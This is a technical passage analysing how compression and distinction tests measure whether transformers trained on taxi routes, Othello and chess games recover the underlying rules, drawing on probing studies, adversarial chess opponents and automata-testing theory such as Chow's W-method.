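A simpler measure, the share of rides without an illegal turn, ranks the models at least as well. In the table above, it puts all five in the same order as detour success. In the results of Teoh and colleagues, the share of valid rides on new pairs also matches the order of the detour results, apart from the tie at the top, although some of the differences are only a tenth of a percentage point. The ranking depends on which pairs are tested. On pairs that resembled their training data, the three original Manhattan models produced 96% to 99% legal routes, and the shortest-path model looked as good as the random-walk one. The measure is also a poor guide to how severely a model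 will fail, since a model that made no illegal turns on 71.7% of distant rides completed none under heavy detours.

A model can do well on detours and badly on compression, or the reverse, because the two tests have different requirements. To complete a detour, the model's top-ranked turn must be legal at every step, and the route must reach the destination. To pass a compression pair, the model must accept after one history everything it generates after the other, including turns it would rarely choose. A model that wrongly rejects an unusual but legal turn after some histories therefore scores lower on compression, but may complete just as many detours. The reverse can happen if a model continues past its destination after every history.

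A large difference in compression, such as 0.10 against 0.50, is therefore a good reason to expect a difference in robustness on this map. A difference like 0.65 against 0.71 is too small to support that expectation, and a developer who cares about detours should run the detour test directly.

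## When a low score has another cause

A low compression or distinction score shows that a model's accepted continuations do not fit the true automaton, but not why. The model may never have learned the map, or it may have learned its training data well, but those data follow narrower rules than the map does. It may have had too few samples to learn every legal option. Or it may track the taxi's position correctly at first and lose it only later, on a long and unusual ride.

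### Training rides that never take a detour

Vafa and colleagues assume that every training sequence is legal, but they allow for legal sequences that cannot appear in training. In two of their three Manhattan datasets, most legal sequences cannot appear. Leaving ties aside, there is only one shortest route from an intersection to a destination. A model trained on shortest routes gets no examples of a taxi with that destination taking any other legal turn at that intersection, so it reduces its training loss by giving those turns almost no probability.

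A navigator with a perfect map would still get poor distinction scores if it accepted only the shortest route from its current corner. It would predict shortest-path data perfectly, and its compression score would be 1 because what it accepts depends only on the current corner and the destination. But no continuation in a boundary is the beginning of another, so a single route can match at most one of them. If the true boundary between two corners contains 15 continuations, recall is at most 1/15. The navigator's own boundary is a single continuation, which ends where the shortest routes from the two corners first differ. If that last turn is also legal from the second corner, precision is 0.

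The shortest-path model's low distinction scores could therefore come from its data, even if its map had no gaps. Its compression score of 0.10 is harder to explain this way, since the imaginary navigator would get a perfect one. The best explanation based on the data is that the test uses random walks as histories. A long random walk is hardly ever the shortest route to anywhere, because turning back once rules it out. Shortest-path data contain nothing like these histories, so the data do not determine what should follow such a walk. Two networks could fit the data equally well even if one handled every route to a corner alike and the other behaved erratically after unfamiliar routes. The low score shows that training produced the second kind of network.

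A low score on unfamiliar histories is still a real finding, because the definition of recovery makes no exception for them. This is reasonable for a test of map knowledge, since someone who knows the streets can take over from a lost driver at any corner. But the score is evidence that the model did not generalize from its data to the map, not that it learned the data badly.

### Legal futures and predicted futures

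With noisy shortest paths, even a perfect predictor should fail the compression test for some pairs of sequences. This is an inference from how Vafa and colleagues built the dataset, and they do not discuss it.

Each ride in this dataset follows one of the 50 sets of street delays from start to finish. The route so far is therefore evidence about which set produced it, and the set determines the rest of the route. Suppose routes A and B reach the same corner and have the same destination. Route A fits 12 of the 50 sets, and the taxi goes north next under all 12. Route B fits 10 sets, and the taxi goes north under 4 of them and east under 6. A perfect predictor assigns east zero probability after A but a large probability after B. Both turns are legal after both routes, so the predictor fails the compression test on this pair even though it has made no mistake.

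The example depends on the difference between legal and predicted futures. Two histories have the same *legal futures* if the same continuations are legal after both, which makes them equivalent in the sense of the Myhill–Nerode theorem. They have the same *predicted futures* if each continuation has the same probability after both. Computational mechanics, which studies how much of the past a predictor needs to remember, groups histories by their predicted futures and calls the groups *causal states*. Next-token training rewards a model for learning causal states, but the compression test checks for Myhill–Nerode classes.

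*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* makes a related argument about transformers trained on the output of a hidden process. One such process repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Someone who has just seen a 1 can't tell from that symbol alone whether it was the fixed 1 or the random bit, and has to use earlier symbols to work out how likely each is. A good predictor therefore has to both infer the process and keep track of how likely each hidden state is. In the noisy taxi data, the set of delays is hidden in the same way.

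Two states can also have the same predicted future but different legal ones. Suppose two chess positions differ only in whether White may still castle. If nobody in the training games ever castles, a model can treat the two positions as the same without predicting any worse, but this lowers its distinction recall.

Some evidence suggests that the noisy model follows one set of delays through a ride. Vafa and colleagues report that 94% of its routes were the shortest under at least one of the 50 sets, but this is only suggestive, because many short routes would be shortest under some set anyway. The model's compression score is also lower than that of the model trained without noise (0.05 against 0.10), as one would expect if it separated histories by their likely delays. But the two models also differ in size and amount of training data. Most of the random walks in the test probably fit none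 of the 50 sets, so much of the noisy model's low score may have the same cause as the other shortest-path model's.

A fairer test for this dataset would use an automaton whose state includes the sets of delays that are still possible. This automaton would be much larger than the street map but still finite.

### Why random walks are the cleaner case

This explanation does not apply to the random-walk model. The reason follows from how Vafa and colleagues generated its rides, although their paper does not include the derivation. All lengths from 3 to 100 turns are equally likely, and so are all exits from a corner.

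Take a history h of t turns, and a continuation f of m further turns that ends at the destination. Write d(v) for the number of exits at corner v. The probability of the whole walk is the probability of its starting point, times that of its length, times 1/d(v) for every corner where the taxi chooses an exit. Given the history, everything that belongs to the first t turns is fixed and cancels:

P(f | h) ∝ ∏ 1/d(v) if t + m ≤ 100, and 0 otherwise

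The product runs over the corners in the continuation, so if two histories share the current corner, the destination and the number of turns so far, their predicted futures are identical.

The two histories in a compression pair agree on all three, so a perfect predictor of random-walk data would pass every pair at any acceptance threshold. The actual model passes only half the pairs, so on the other half it differs from a perfect predictor of its own data.

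The data contain few rides to distant destinations, so a trained predictor has to extrapolate for them, even though a perfect predictor is well defined for such rides.

### What samples cannot teach

Another possible explanation for a low score is that no learner could have met the standard, because recovery requires completeness as well as soundness. Balogh and Jelasity test only for soundness because of Gold's 1967 result and a 2024 result by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan. Kleinberg and Mullainathan are also two of the five people who developed the compression and distinction tests.

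In Gold's setting, a learner sees legal sequences one after another and guesses the rules after each. It succeeds if it eventually settles on the right rules. Suppose the game has a single column, which may have any finite number of slots or no limit. If the longest game so far has 20 moves, the column may have 20 slots, or the players may have stopped early. A learner that guesses "no limit" too soon will never find out that it is wrong, because legal games contain no illegal moves. If it instead always guesses the length of the longest game so far, it will eventually be right about any finite column, but it will keep changing its guess forever if there is no limit. Gold proved that no strategy avoids both problems.

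Kleinberg and Mullainathan set an easier goal, in which the learner only has to produce new legal sequences, not identify the rules. They prove that this is possible in the limit for any countable list of candidate languages, as long as each language contains infinitely many sequences. From some point on, the learner is sound, but it may be far from complete.

Gold's result is a weaker explanation for a low score in Manhattan than it seems, because it requires an unlimited range of possible worlds. With a fixed number of intersections and directions, only finitely many street maps are possible, and a learner given these limits can in principle identify the right one. The theorem also doesn't account for how often things happen. The random-walk data contain roughly a million turns per intersection, and each exit is equally likely, so a street that never appears almost certainly doesn't exist.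 In Othello, the model trained on random games scores close to 1 on all three measures, so varied samples can be enough.

The problem is more serious for data that people or algorithms generate with a purpose. Balogh and Jelasity point out that a model trained on good chess games cannot tell an illegal move from a strategically bad one, because it sees neither. They therefore trained half their models on targets that spread probability equally over all legal options. This should have made completeness easier to learn, but the models became less sound. Against an opponent playing random legal moves, models trained on human games from the website Lichess made an illegal move in 10.7% of games after ordinary training and in 91.4% after the new training. This rate rose on all six datasets.

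Part of the reason may be that these models always play their most probable move. If a model divides its probability among many legal moves, each gets a small share, and a modest error can make an illegal move the most probable. That would not fully explain the result for random games, where ordinary training also spreads the probability widely. Balogh and Jelasity did not measure completeness, so we don't know how much completeness the models gained in return.

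Incompleteness alone does not lower the compression score, since the imaginary navigator is extremely incomplete and still scores perfectly. A model fails a pair of histories only if it leaves out an option after one but not the other. This can happen when the option appeared in the training data after some kinds of route but not others.

A tester can separate the two faults with little extra work by checking the token that makes a pair fail against the true rules. If the token is legal, the model is incomplete after the second history; if it is illegal, the model is unsound after the first. Two models could both have a compression score of 0.5 even though one never suggests an illegal turn and the other suggests them constantly.

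### A map inside the random-walk model

The random-walk model is the strongest case for another cause. Neither the data nor the theory does much to explain its failures, which *World Modeling in Transformers* traces to how the model tracks position during a ride.

The researchers computed a characteristic vector for each intersection by averaging the network's hidden vector there over many rides and subtracting the overall average. They then read the taxi's position by finding the intersection whose vector was closest to the network's current state. At layer 18 of 48, this gave the right intersection 99.7% of the time on held-out rides.

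Being able to read a position from a model does not prove that the model uses it. Balogh and Jelasity found that in most of their chess models, the board position they could read from the network had no causal role in predicting the next move. *World Modeling in Transformers* therefore includes an intervention. When the taxi is one turn from its destination, the researchers subtract the vector for its intersection and add the vector for another intersection, from which a different turn leads to the same destination. In 200 such cases, the model chose the correct turn for the substituted position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when the researchers used the vectors of random intersections and 0% without the edit.

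The evidence that the model also represents the streets is good but less complete. The vectors alone were enough to recover the exact set of legal turns at 99.4% of intersections. To test whether the model represents where those turns lead, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the next intersection from the network's state and a turn. The classifiers were right for 89.2% of turns from intersections that were not in their training data. In a more artificial test, the researchers inserted an intersection's vector and supplied a turn. The vector that grew most was that of the correct next intersection for 76.6% of streets. The study's description of the map as highly faithful therefore fits the intersections better than the connections between them.

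The same methods give very different results for the two shortest-path models. The researchers could read the position reliably (at least 90% of the time) at only 12.7% of intersections for the shortest-path model and 17.1% for the noisy one, against 99.6% for the random-walk model. They recovered the exact set of legal turns at 18.1% and 22.3% of intersections. Always guessing the most common set would be right at 9.6%. Both models do represent the direction of the destination, but they seem to have learned little of the map, so their low scores are not false alarms.

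This conclusion depends somewhat on the method. A trained linear probe read the shortest-path model's position correctly 92.3% of the time, close to the figure Vafa and colleagues had reported, while the averaged vectors gave the correct position 53.9% of the time. The model does contain the position information, but editing the position along the probe's directions changed the model's next turn less often than editing it along the averaged vectors did.

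### How the model loses its place

The network stores 4,516 intersection vectors mostly within 244 dimensions, so they overlap, an arrangement called *superposition*. The signal for the true intersection is usually much stronger than the interference from the others. When that signal weakens, the vector for a wrong intersection can become the most active, and the model may accept turns that are legal there but not at the taxi's actual position.

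Many of these errors do no harm. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar vectors, so a model that confuses two of them often still chooses a legal turn. It can then recover by using its stored positions from earlier in the ride. When the researchers removed all past positions from rides of about 30 turns, their accuracy in reading the current position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping the last six positions restored it to 91.7%, and keeping the last twenty restored it to 99.2%.

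The signal weakens most when the taxi has already made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 turns from its destination. Only 0.1% of states in ordinary rides fit this description. When the model drove between random, mostly distant pairs of intersections, 5.4% of states did, and these states accounted for 57.4% of the illegal turns.

The compression test often puts the model in the same situation. Researchers examined 146 pairs of histories and read the correct shared intersection after both histories in every pair, including the 94 that failed. The position signal at the end of the histories was only about 5% weaker in the failing pairs, and the interference was practically the same. The failures therefore did not happen because the model placed the taxi at two different corners when the comparison began.

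### The same histories with a farther destination

The experiment in which compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167 tests this more directly. The researchers fixed two 12-turn routes to each of 60 intersections and changed only the destination, placing it in each of seven distance ranges. In 419 of the 420 cases, they read the correct intersection after both routes, even at the distances where most pairs failed.

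In the table below, the second-to-last column shows the score that the formula for independent faults would predict if every illegal turn caused a disagreement. The last column reverses the calculation and gives the rate of disagreement that would produce the actual score. Neither column comes from the study.

| Turns to destination | Median continuation | Illegal turns per 1,000 | Actual score | Predicted score | Implied disagreements per 1,000 |
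|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 | 0.06 | 0.983 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 5–11 | 43 | 0.10 | 1.000 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 12–20 | 62 | 0.11 | 0.933 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| 21–30 | 72 | 0.27 | 0.817 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| 31–45 | 83 | 1.18 | 0.700 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 46–60 | 86 | 4.45 | 0.400 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| 61–99 | 85 | 9.18 | 0.167 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

Up to 20 turns from the destination, 175 of 180 pairs pass, so the model is almost perfectly consistent at the distances it learned best in training. The score of about 0.5 in the main experiment is an average that also includes far destinations, where the model is unreliable.

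The actual scores are much higher than the predicted ones, partly because a pair still passes if the model accepts the same illegal turn after both histories. In the second row, 60 pairs produced 1,800 continuations of about 43 turns, so the model must have made around eight illegal turns. Every pair passed, so the model accepted each of those turns after the other history too. This is plausible because by that stage the two rides share their recent positions and their destination, and the model may lose track of its position in the same way on both.

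Clustering is probably another reason. If the illegal turns in the last row were spread evenly, roughly half of all continuations would contain one, or about 16 of the 30 for each pair. Ten of the 60 pairs passed all the same. Either they had far fewer illegal turns than average, or the model accepted the same ones after both histories. The published figures don't show which. (A pair can also fail over a legal turn, which would lower the actual score and so cannot explain why it is higher than predicted.)

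*World Modeling in Transformers* reports a correlation of −0.957 between the score and the rate of illegal turns across the seven distance ranges, and presents this as support for the view that compression largely tracks failures to keep the position. The correlation adds little by itself, because both quantities change with distance, as would anything else that gets worse on longer trips. The midpoint of each range correlates with the score even more strongly, at about −0.99. The constant routes are better evidence because they rule out the simplest alternative, that the model misidentified its starting position.

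### How much of the low score this explains

To test the cause, the researchers added the vector for the taxi's true intersection after every turn, both when the model generated continuations and when they checked those continuations. Compression rose from 0.524 to 0.691. Success on the hardest detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and among rides between distant points, the share with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

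Adding the vector cut compression failures by about a third, from 47.6% of pairs to 30.9%. This drop may slightly overstate the role of position, since adding the same vector to both rides could make them more alike whatever the vector represents. That effect can't explain the improvement on single rides, so the added signal does help the model keep its place. The remaining failures could still come from the model losing its place, because one addition at one layer may not fully correct the problem.

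Comparing models gives another reason to doubt that compression mainly measures how often a model loses its place. On rides between distant points, the original random-walk model lost its place at 1.52% of steps, a smaller model with the same kind of training at 0.56%, and one that also learned to predict its next hidden state at 0.24%. Despite these large differences, all three have compression scores between 0.52 and 0.56.

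Some of the failures must therefore have a cause that the slip rate does not measure. One possible cause is that a legal turn's probability falls just below the acceptance threshold after one of the histories. Separate counts of the pairs that failed over legal and illegal turns would largely settle whether this is the explanation, but the study does not include them.

The smaller model's training history best shows why a low score should not be taken to mean that a model has no map. After 10,000 training updates, its compression score was 0.081, slightly lower than the shortest-path model's 0.101. But its intersection vectors already gave the exact set of legal turns 99.4% of the time, against 18.1% for the shortest-path model. By the end of training, its compression score had risen to 0.484, while the figure for legal turns had hardly changed. The researchers could now read the current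 position more reliably and better predict where each turn would lead. So two models can have nearly the same compression score even though only one has learned which turns are legal almost everywhere.

### Whether an unreliable map counts as recovery

The random-walk model still fails to recover the automaton. Vafa and colleagues define recovery by which sequences the model accepts, so a faithful map inside the network is not enough if the model sometimes fails to use it. This is the right standard for a passenger, because a taxi that loses track of its location takes wrong turns however good its map is.

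The internal evidence does count against their stronger claim that the model has an incoherent map. They inferred this from its behaviour, but a model with a good map can behave the same way if it tracks its position unreliably. Which of these is the cause affects how to improve the model. If the map were missing, the obvious remedy would be to train on rides that cover the streets more thoroughly. *World Modeling in Transformers* instead suggests training on more rides that are still far from their destination after many turns, which addresses the tracking.

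The failing pairs are still cases of fragmentation. Suppose histories s₁ and s₂ lead to the same state, and the model accepts the same turns after both until they have continued along the same 60 turns, x. It then accepts some next turn after one but not the other. The longer histories s₁x and s₂x also lead to a single state, and the model treats them differently. The fragmentation therefore occurs 60 turns after the state where the continuation began, but the published procedure lowers the score of that earlier state.

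A tester could correct for this by recording how far into the continuation the first disagreement appears. If it appears on the first or second turn, the model probably treats the two histories as different places. If it appears only after 60 turns, and only when the destination is far away, the model more likely loses track of its position along the way.

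## Incoherence that the tests let through

High scores can mislead too, because a model can do well on both tests and still be wrong about its world in ways that matter to its users. Most of the examples below are invented models, since we can give an invented model a single fault and work out how it affects the scores. Measurements of trained models follow where they are relevant to the same fault.

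### Illegal turns accepted after both histories

Compression checks whether a model accepts the same continuations after both histories of a pair, not whether those continuations are legal. If the model accepts an illegal continuation after both histories, that continuation isn't in the model's boundary and has no effect on the score.

Suppose a model's map of Manhattan is exact except for one added street that doesn't exist. Whichever way a taxi reaches the corner where this street begins, the model accepts the false turn, so its compression score is 1. Distinction recall can reveal the street, but only if the taxi can make the false turn within five tokens of the second state in a pair. A taxi can reach a typical corner within four turns from at most about 40 corners, counting the corner itself, so fewer than 1% of random pairs can lose any recall.

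Trained models can have this fault too. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, the random-walk model made about one illegal turn in 10,000 when the destination was 5 to 11 turns away, yet its compression score at that distance was 1. With little extra effort, a tester could catch such turns by checking every generated continuation against the true rules, including those from pairs that pass, and could report the illegal share next to the compression score.

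### Illegal tokens below the threshold

An illegal token counts against a model only if its probability exceeds ε. The vocabulary for Vafa and colleagues' map includes 4,580 intersection tokens, all illegal once the taxi starts moving. A model could give each of them a probability of 0.0002 after every history, or 0.916 in total, and divide the remaining 0.084 equally among the legal tokens. No intersection has more than four exits, so even at the destination, where the end marker is also legal, each legal token would have a probability of at least 0.0168.

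At ε = 0.01, this model accepts exactly the right continuations and scores 1 on compression, distinction and the next-token test. But more than nine in ten turns sampled from its full distribution will be illegal.

No trained model is likely to be that strange, and the random-walk model seems to have little of this fault. The illegal turns examined in the distinction test nearly always had probabilities of 0.0001 or less. If seven illegal tokens each had a probability of 0.0001 at every one of 50 steps, about 3% of sampled rides would contain at least one. A user who always takes the most probable turn would never see these illegal turns.

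### Confused states that random pairs miss

An average over random pairs barely changes when a model confuses a few states. In the two-column game with ten slots per column, the earlier model treats the board (4, 6) as (5, 5). Fewer than 2% of all pairs include the misjudged board, so the average recall would stay above 0.98 even if the model got all of them wrong. On the map, which has 21 million states, the effect of one confused state would be far too small to measure.

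The tests can also miss widespread confusion if the confused states allow the same continuations for long enough. Suppose many corners have a neighbour with the same legal continuations for the next five turns, and a model treats each of these corners as its neighbour. This swap changes no continuation of five tokens or fewer, so recall with k = 5 stays the same for every pair. The taxi would go wrong only later, when the legal continuations from the two corners differ.

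Short continuations miss more in some worlds than in others. In cumulative Connect-4 with 1,000 rows, 96.6% of boards have at least five free slots in every column. Every five-move continuation is legal from these boards, so at k = 5 at least 96.6% of pairs have no boundary to test. On the Manhattan map, most random pairs differ within a turn or two.

Even there, the tests can miss a serious fault because of the five-token limit. A model could accept exactly the legal turns at every corner but never accept the end marker, so that no ride ever ends at its destination. This model treats all routes to a corner alike, so its compression score is 1, as long as the software cuts off the endless rides. Its boundaries contain only turns, all of them correct, so its precision is 1. The end marker can appear in a five-token boundary for at most about 1% of states, so recall is at least 0.99. The model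 also passes the next-token test, because driving past the destination is legal.

The random-walk model has a milder version of the same problem. About one in ten of its rides between random intersections made only legal turns but never reached the destination.

### Continuations that the samples seldom reach

The compression test samples continuations from the model. The model accepts any token with a probability above 0.01, so a continuation of three accepted tokens can have a total probability of only about one in a million.

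Suppose a model gives a taxi a 0.02 chance of turning back at each of three successive corners. The model accepts a street after route A that it rejects after route B, but only once the taxi has made all three turns. One draw in 125,000 follows that path, so 30 draws will reveal the difference in about one of 4,000 such pairs. A driver forced to turn back by closed roads at each corner could discover it on a single trip.

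A one-way check can miss much larger differences. In the two-column game with three slots, suppose a model is exact after history 12 but accepts every move after history 21, as if it had no record of the board. It then accepts after 21 every continuation it accepts after 12, so the pair passes however many continuations the tester draws after 12 and checks after 21. The pair fails when the tester reverses the order.

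Distinction recall can miss this fault too. If the model is also exact after history 11, recall for 21 against 11 is 6/6, because the model accepts all six boundary continuations after 21 and rejects them after 11. But precision is only 6/15, and recall for 11 against 21 is 0/4.

Vafa and colleagues' procedure draws the order at random, so about half of such pairs would fail. But if a tester always generated continuations after the more familiar history, a model could get a perfect compression score while losing track of the board after every unfamiliar history.

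### Histories outside the sample

A model may also fail only after histories that the tester is unlikely to draw. Suppose a model plays cumulative Connect-4 without error unless the first ten moves all go into the same column, after which it accepts every column. Only about one random game in 40 million begins that way. The model would score perfectly on any realistic sample, but a player could trigger the fault on purpose in every game.

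The choice of sample also matters a lot in Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues report that at least 96% of the trained models' routes were legal when the origins and destinations came from the test set. For random pairs of intersections, 75% were legal for the shortest-path model, 65% for the noisy one and 80% for the random-walk one. The compression and distinction tests cover distant destinations, but only after two random walks of equal length. In Othello, they cover only openings that happen to reach the same position within 1,000 random games.

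### Chess opponents that search for failures

Balogh and Jelasity's chess experiments are the best evidence of how much random sampling can miss. The experiments did not include compression or distinction scores for any of the 24 models, so the claims below about those tests are inferences.

Each model played Black after ten-move openings from its own training games, always chose its most probable move, and failed if that move was illegal. The strongest opponent was the one described earlier, which picks the legal move that most favours an illegal reply. Balogh and Jelasity also tried four weaker ways of choosing among White's legal moves. The first picks the move to which the model assigns the highest probability, and the second picks the one with the lowest, as in the adversarial detours in Manhattan. The third picks the move after which a probe that reads the board from the network makes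 the largest error, and the fourth picks at random.

The table shows the results for the model trained with ordinary next-token prediction on ten million random games. On test games, 99.86% of its moves were legal. A false ending means the model predicted the end of a game that was not over. The "Other" column is the part of the total that the published breakdown does not explain. The last column counts both players' moves after the opening.

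| White's move | Failed games | Illegal move | False ending | Other | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's most probable legal move | 0.172 | 0.060 | 0.092 | 0.020 | 46.7 |
| Model's least probable legal move | 0.516 | 0.256 | 0.037 | 0.223 | 96.7 |
| Move that most misleads the probe | 0.541 | 0.134 | 0.382 | 0.025 | 43.9 |
| Random legal move | 0.673 | 0.093 | 0.164 | 0.416 | 106.5 |
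| Move that most favours an illegal reply | 0.972 | 0.445 | 0.502 | 0.025 | 51.5 |

The model failed in 17.2% of games when White followed the model's own move probabilities, and in 97.2% against the strongest opponent. Against that opponent it failed about once every 26 replies, compared with about one illegal move in 700 on test games. Failures are rare in ordinary play, but the opponent could reach one quickly from almost every starting position.

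The low-probability detours caused fewer failures than random moves. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that most low-probability moves are essentially random for the model. This is especially plausible here, because in random games every legal move is about equally likely.

However, the totals may make detours look weaker than they are. The "Other" column is large only for the two opponents whose games lasted longest, and Balogh and Jelasity found that many models suddenly became unreliable after 150 moves, the length of the longest games in training. Most of the unexplained failures probably come from games that ran past that length. If we count only clearly illegal moves, detours caused failures in 25.6% of games, compared with 9.3% for random moves and 44.5% for the strongest opponent. A detour test therefore finds faults that random play misses, but misses many that a direct search finds.

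About half of the strongest opponent's wins were false endings. These are errors, because the end marker is illegal until the game is over and the random training games never stop early, but they don't show that the model had lost track of the pieces. The model is bad at recognizing the end of a game even when no opponent is trying to mislead it. Of 11,000 games that ended in checkmate or stalemate, it predicted the end after the last move and nowhere earlier in only 68%.

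Balogh and Jelasity argue that only two of their error types, moving a piece that isn't there and moving an opponent's piece, clearly show that a model has a wrong record of the board. Other errors, such as moving a blocked piece or putting the king next to the other king, could also come from a rule that the model never learned properly. The strongest opponent produced relatively more of these errors, and models trained on random games mostly made them with the king. If a model broke such a rule in the same way after every history, compression would not count the error, but nobody has checked whether these models do this.

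The general result also held with a different transformer architecture and a different way of choosing replies. When Balogh and Jelasity trained LLaMA models, the strongest opponent won 97.9% of games against the corresponding model. When they let the original model sample from its four most probable tokens, the strongest opponent won 95.8%, and the detours became almost as effective, with a failure rate of 94.4%. So the model gave considerable probability to illegal replies in many positions where its first choice was legal.

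### Unfamiliar openings

The model trained on sixteen million human games looks much sounder when games start from openings in its training data. The strongest opponent won a little under 39% of those games. Balogh and Jelasity then replaced these openings with random legal ones, which people would hardly ever play. The figures below are shares of failed games.

| White's move | Familiar, 10 moves | Random, 20 moves | Random, 40 moves | Random, 60 moves |
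|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's most probable legal move | 0.287 | 0.203 | 0.244 | 0.351 |
| Random legal move | 0.107 | 0.244 | 0.360 | 0.495 |
| Move that most favours an illegal reply | about 0.39 | 0.667 | 0.785 | 0.864 |

After 20 random moves, the model failed less often when White followed the model's preferences, but its failure rate against the strongest opponent rose by 28 percentage points. A tester who only let the model continue games by itself would have concluded that unfamiliar openings did no harm.

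Balogh and Jelasity take the increase as evidence that the model hasn't learned the abstract rules of chess. But the random openings are also longer than the familiar ones, so some of the increase could come from starting deeper in the game. Testing familiar openings of 20, 40 and 60 moves would separate the effect of length from the effect of randomness.

### Would the chess models have scored well?

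A model might get high compression and distinction scores and still lose 97% of these games, but the chess study doesn't show this, because the models might have scored badly on compression too.

A rough calculation for the model trained on random games shows why. If it generated 30 continuations of about 87 moves each, and 0.14% of those moves were illegal, each pair of histories would produce between three and four illegal moves on average. If these occurred independently and the model rejected each one after the other history, only about 3% of pairs would pass. If it accepted them after both histories, they would not lower the score. The study does not show which case is closer to the truth.

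The Othello model trained on random games would make a better test case, because it scored close to 1 on all three measures and performed well under adversarial detours. A tester could play against it using the strongest chess opponent's method for choosing moves. This search is slower than a detour test, taking about 29 seconds per chess game compared with 1.5, but it is still practical for 1,000 games. A high failure rate would show directly that a model can score well and still have faults that an opponent can easily expose. A low rate would suggest that the chess results have more to do with how hard chess is to learn.

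### What a finite test can prove

An adversary's failure to find an error doesn't prove that a model is right. Edward Moore studied the underlying problem in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), where an experimenter can only feed inputs to a machine and record its outputs. Moore proved that for any machine and any such experiment, some other machine would give the same results in that experiment but different ones in another. This holds even if the experimenter has several identical copies of the machine and can try a different input sequence on each.

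If the longest input sequence has L tokens, another machine can behave identically for L tokens and differently at the next one. Similarly, Lee and Yannakakis note in *Conformance Testing* that a software test of any length may never reach the faulty part of the program.

Phillips notes in *Computability and Probabilistic machines* that Moore considered only machines with no random elements. A trained model meets this condition once the tester fixes its weights and an acceptance threshold, because it then always accepts the same tokens after the same history.

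The theorem doesn't rule out proof in a world where every sequence is short. The two-column game with three slots per column has 69 legal histories. By Proposition 2.3, a tester who checks the accepted next tokens after all 69 knows for certain whether the model has recovered the game. With ten slots per column, the tester would have to check 705,431 histories, and for Manhattan rides of up to 100 turns, roughly 10⁴⁰.

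### Chow's method

A tester who assumes a limit on the size of the machine needs far fewer checks. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, describes how to do this for the control structure of a program, using a procedure now known as the W-method. Chow tested a possibly faulty design and assumed a limit on the size of the correct version. Here the correct automaton is known, so the limit applies to the model. The proof works either way because it needs only one known machine and a limit on the size of the other.

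Let the true automaton have n states, no two of them equivalent, and suppose that an automaton with at most m states (m ≥ n) could describe everything the model accepts. The tester then takes four steps:

1. Choose a set P of input sequences that reaches every state and follows every transition out of it.
2. Choose a set W of sequences that separates every two states, so that the responses to W identify the state.
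3. Form a set Z by putting every possible sequence of 0 to m − n tokens in front of each sequence in W.
4. Run every sequence in P followed by every sequence in Z, and compare the model's responses with the correct ones.

If all the responses agree, the model and the true automaton are equivalent. The sequences in P bring the model to each state and transition, and those in W check that it has reached the right state. The extra tokens in Z are meant to expose any additional states the model might have.

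In the two-column game with ten slots per column, W needs only two sequences, ten 1s and ten 2s, because the number of legal moves before the first illegal one equals the free space in that column. No move is legal from either the full board or the reject state, so we treat them as one state. This leaves 121 states with two transitions each, so P contains 243 sequences, including the empty one. If the model has no more than 121 states, the tester needs 486 sequences, compared with 705,431 histories for the exhaustive check.

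Chow also distinguishes *operation errors*, where a machine gives the wrong output, from *transfer errors*, where it goes to the wrong next state. A test that follows each transition once finds all operation errors but can miss transfer errors, as *Test selection based on finite state model* (1991) also notes. Likewise, even if the next-token test covered every turn at every corner, it could miss a model that accepts a legal turn and then continues from the wrong corner.

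Chow tried the method with pencil and paper on three designs. One, a process-control module with five states and four inputs, required 48 test sequences. Those sequences revealed an error that a test covering every transition, or even every pair of consecutive transitions, could have missed.

### The missing bound for a transformer

Most of the assumptions behind this kind of test are easy to meet with a transformer, but the limit on the number of states is hard to meet. Lee and Yannakakis list the usual assumptions, including that the machine doesn't change during the test and has the same inputs as the specification. Chow's procedure also needs a reliable way to return to the start, which a tester can do by beginning a new sequence.

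Chow relied on human judgement for this number. In all three of his applications, he assumed that the correct version had as many states as the design. That is reasonable when an engineer has written down a design with seven states, but nobody writes down the states of a transformer, and training doesn't directly indicate how many it has.

The limit matters because the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of extra states. In the ten-slot game, allowing ten extra states raises the number of sequences from 486 to 994,842, which is more than the exhaustive check requires. On the map, a ride in progress has nine possible next tokens, so each extra state makes the test about nine times as large. Even with no extra states, the map has about 190 million transitions to cover.

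A tester can always claim some limit on the number of states. Peleska (2008) points out that hardware makes every real system finite, but that the resulting limit is too large for any practical equivalence test. Input length also sets a limit, because a transformer can't have more states than there are sequences it can read. For rides of up to 100 tokens, that allows around 10¹⁰¹ states. Checking every ride would take less work than an equivalence test with a limit that high.

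Changing the network's design might help less than one would hope. Suppose a network could carry only 25 bits of information from one token to the next. It would have at most 33.6 million states, compared with the map's 21 million. With room for 12.6 million extra states, the number of tests would still be about nine to the power of 12.6 million. The limit would be useful only if it were almost exactly the true number of states.

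Good compression scores can't provide such a limit either. Fragmentation creates extra states, so claiming that a model has none assumes the answer to the question being tested. A model with a sampled score of 0.98, or even 1.00, could still have any number of extra states on histories that the tester didn't sample.

Random sampling supports a weaker guarantee that doesn't require a limit on the number of states. If 1,000 independently drawn pairs all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of pairs drawn the same way would fail the same test. The guarantee doesn't cover pairs drawn differently, such as those that arise when an opponent chooses the moves.

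## Other ways to compare histories that share or differ in state

Many of the weaknesses described so far arise because the tests compare continuations only by whether the model accepts them. A tester can use the same pairs of histories but compare something else, such as the model's probabilities, the vectors and neurons inside the network, or what the model learns from a new task.

### Distances between continuation distributions

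The smallest change is to drop the threshold and compare the probabilities directly. Let P₁(x) and P₂(x) be the probabilities of continuation x after histories s₁ and s₂. The *total variation distance* between them is:

D(s₁, s₂) = ½ ∑ₓ |P₁(x) − P₂(x)|

The sum runs over all continuations of a chosen length. The distance is 0 if the model gives every continuation the same probability after both histories, and 1 if no continuation has a nonzero probability after both. It should be small for two histories that lead to the same state and large for two that lead to different states.

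The table gives the distance in the two-column game with three slots per column. Each model divides its probability equally among the moves it accepts.

| Comparison | 1 move | 2 moves | 3 moves | 4 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
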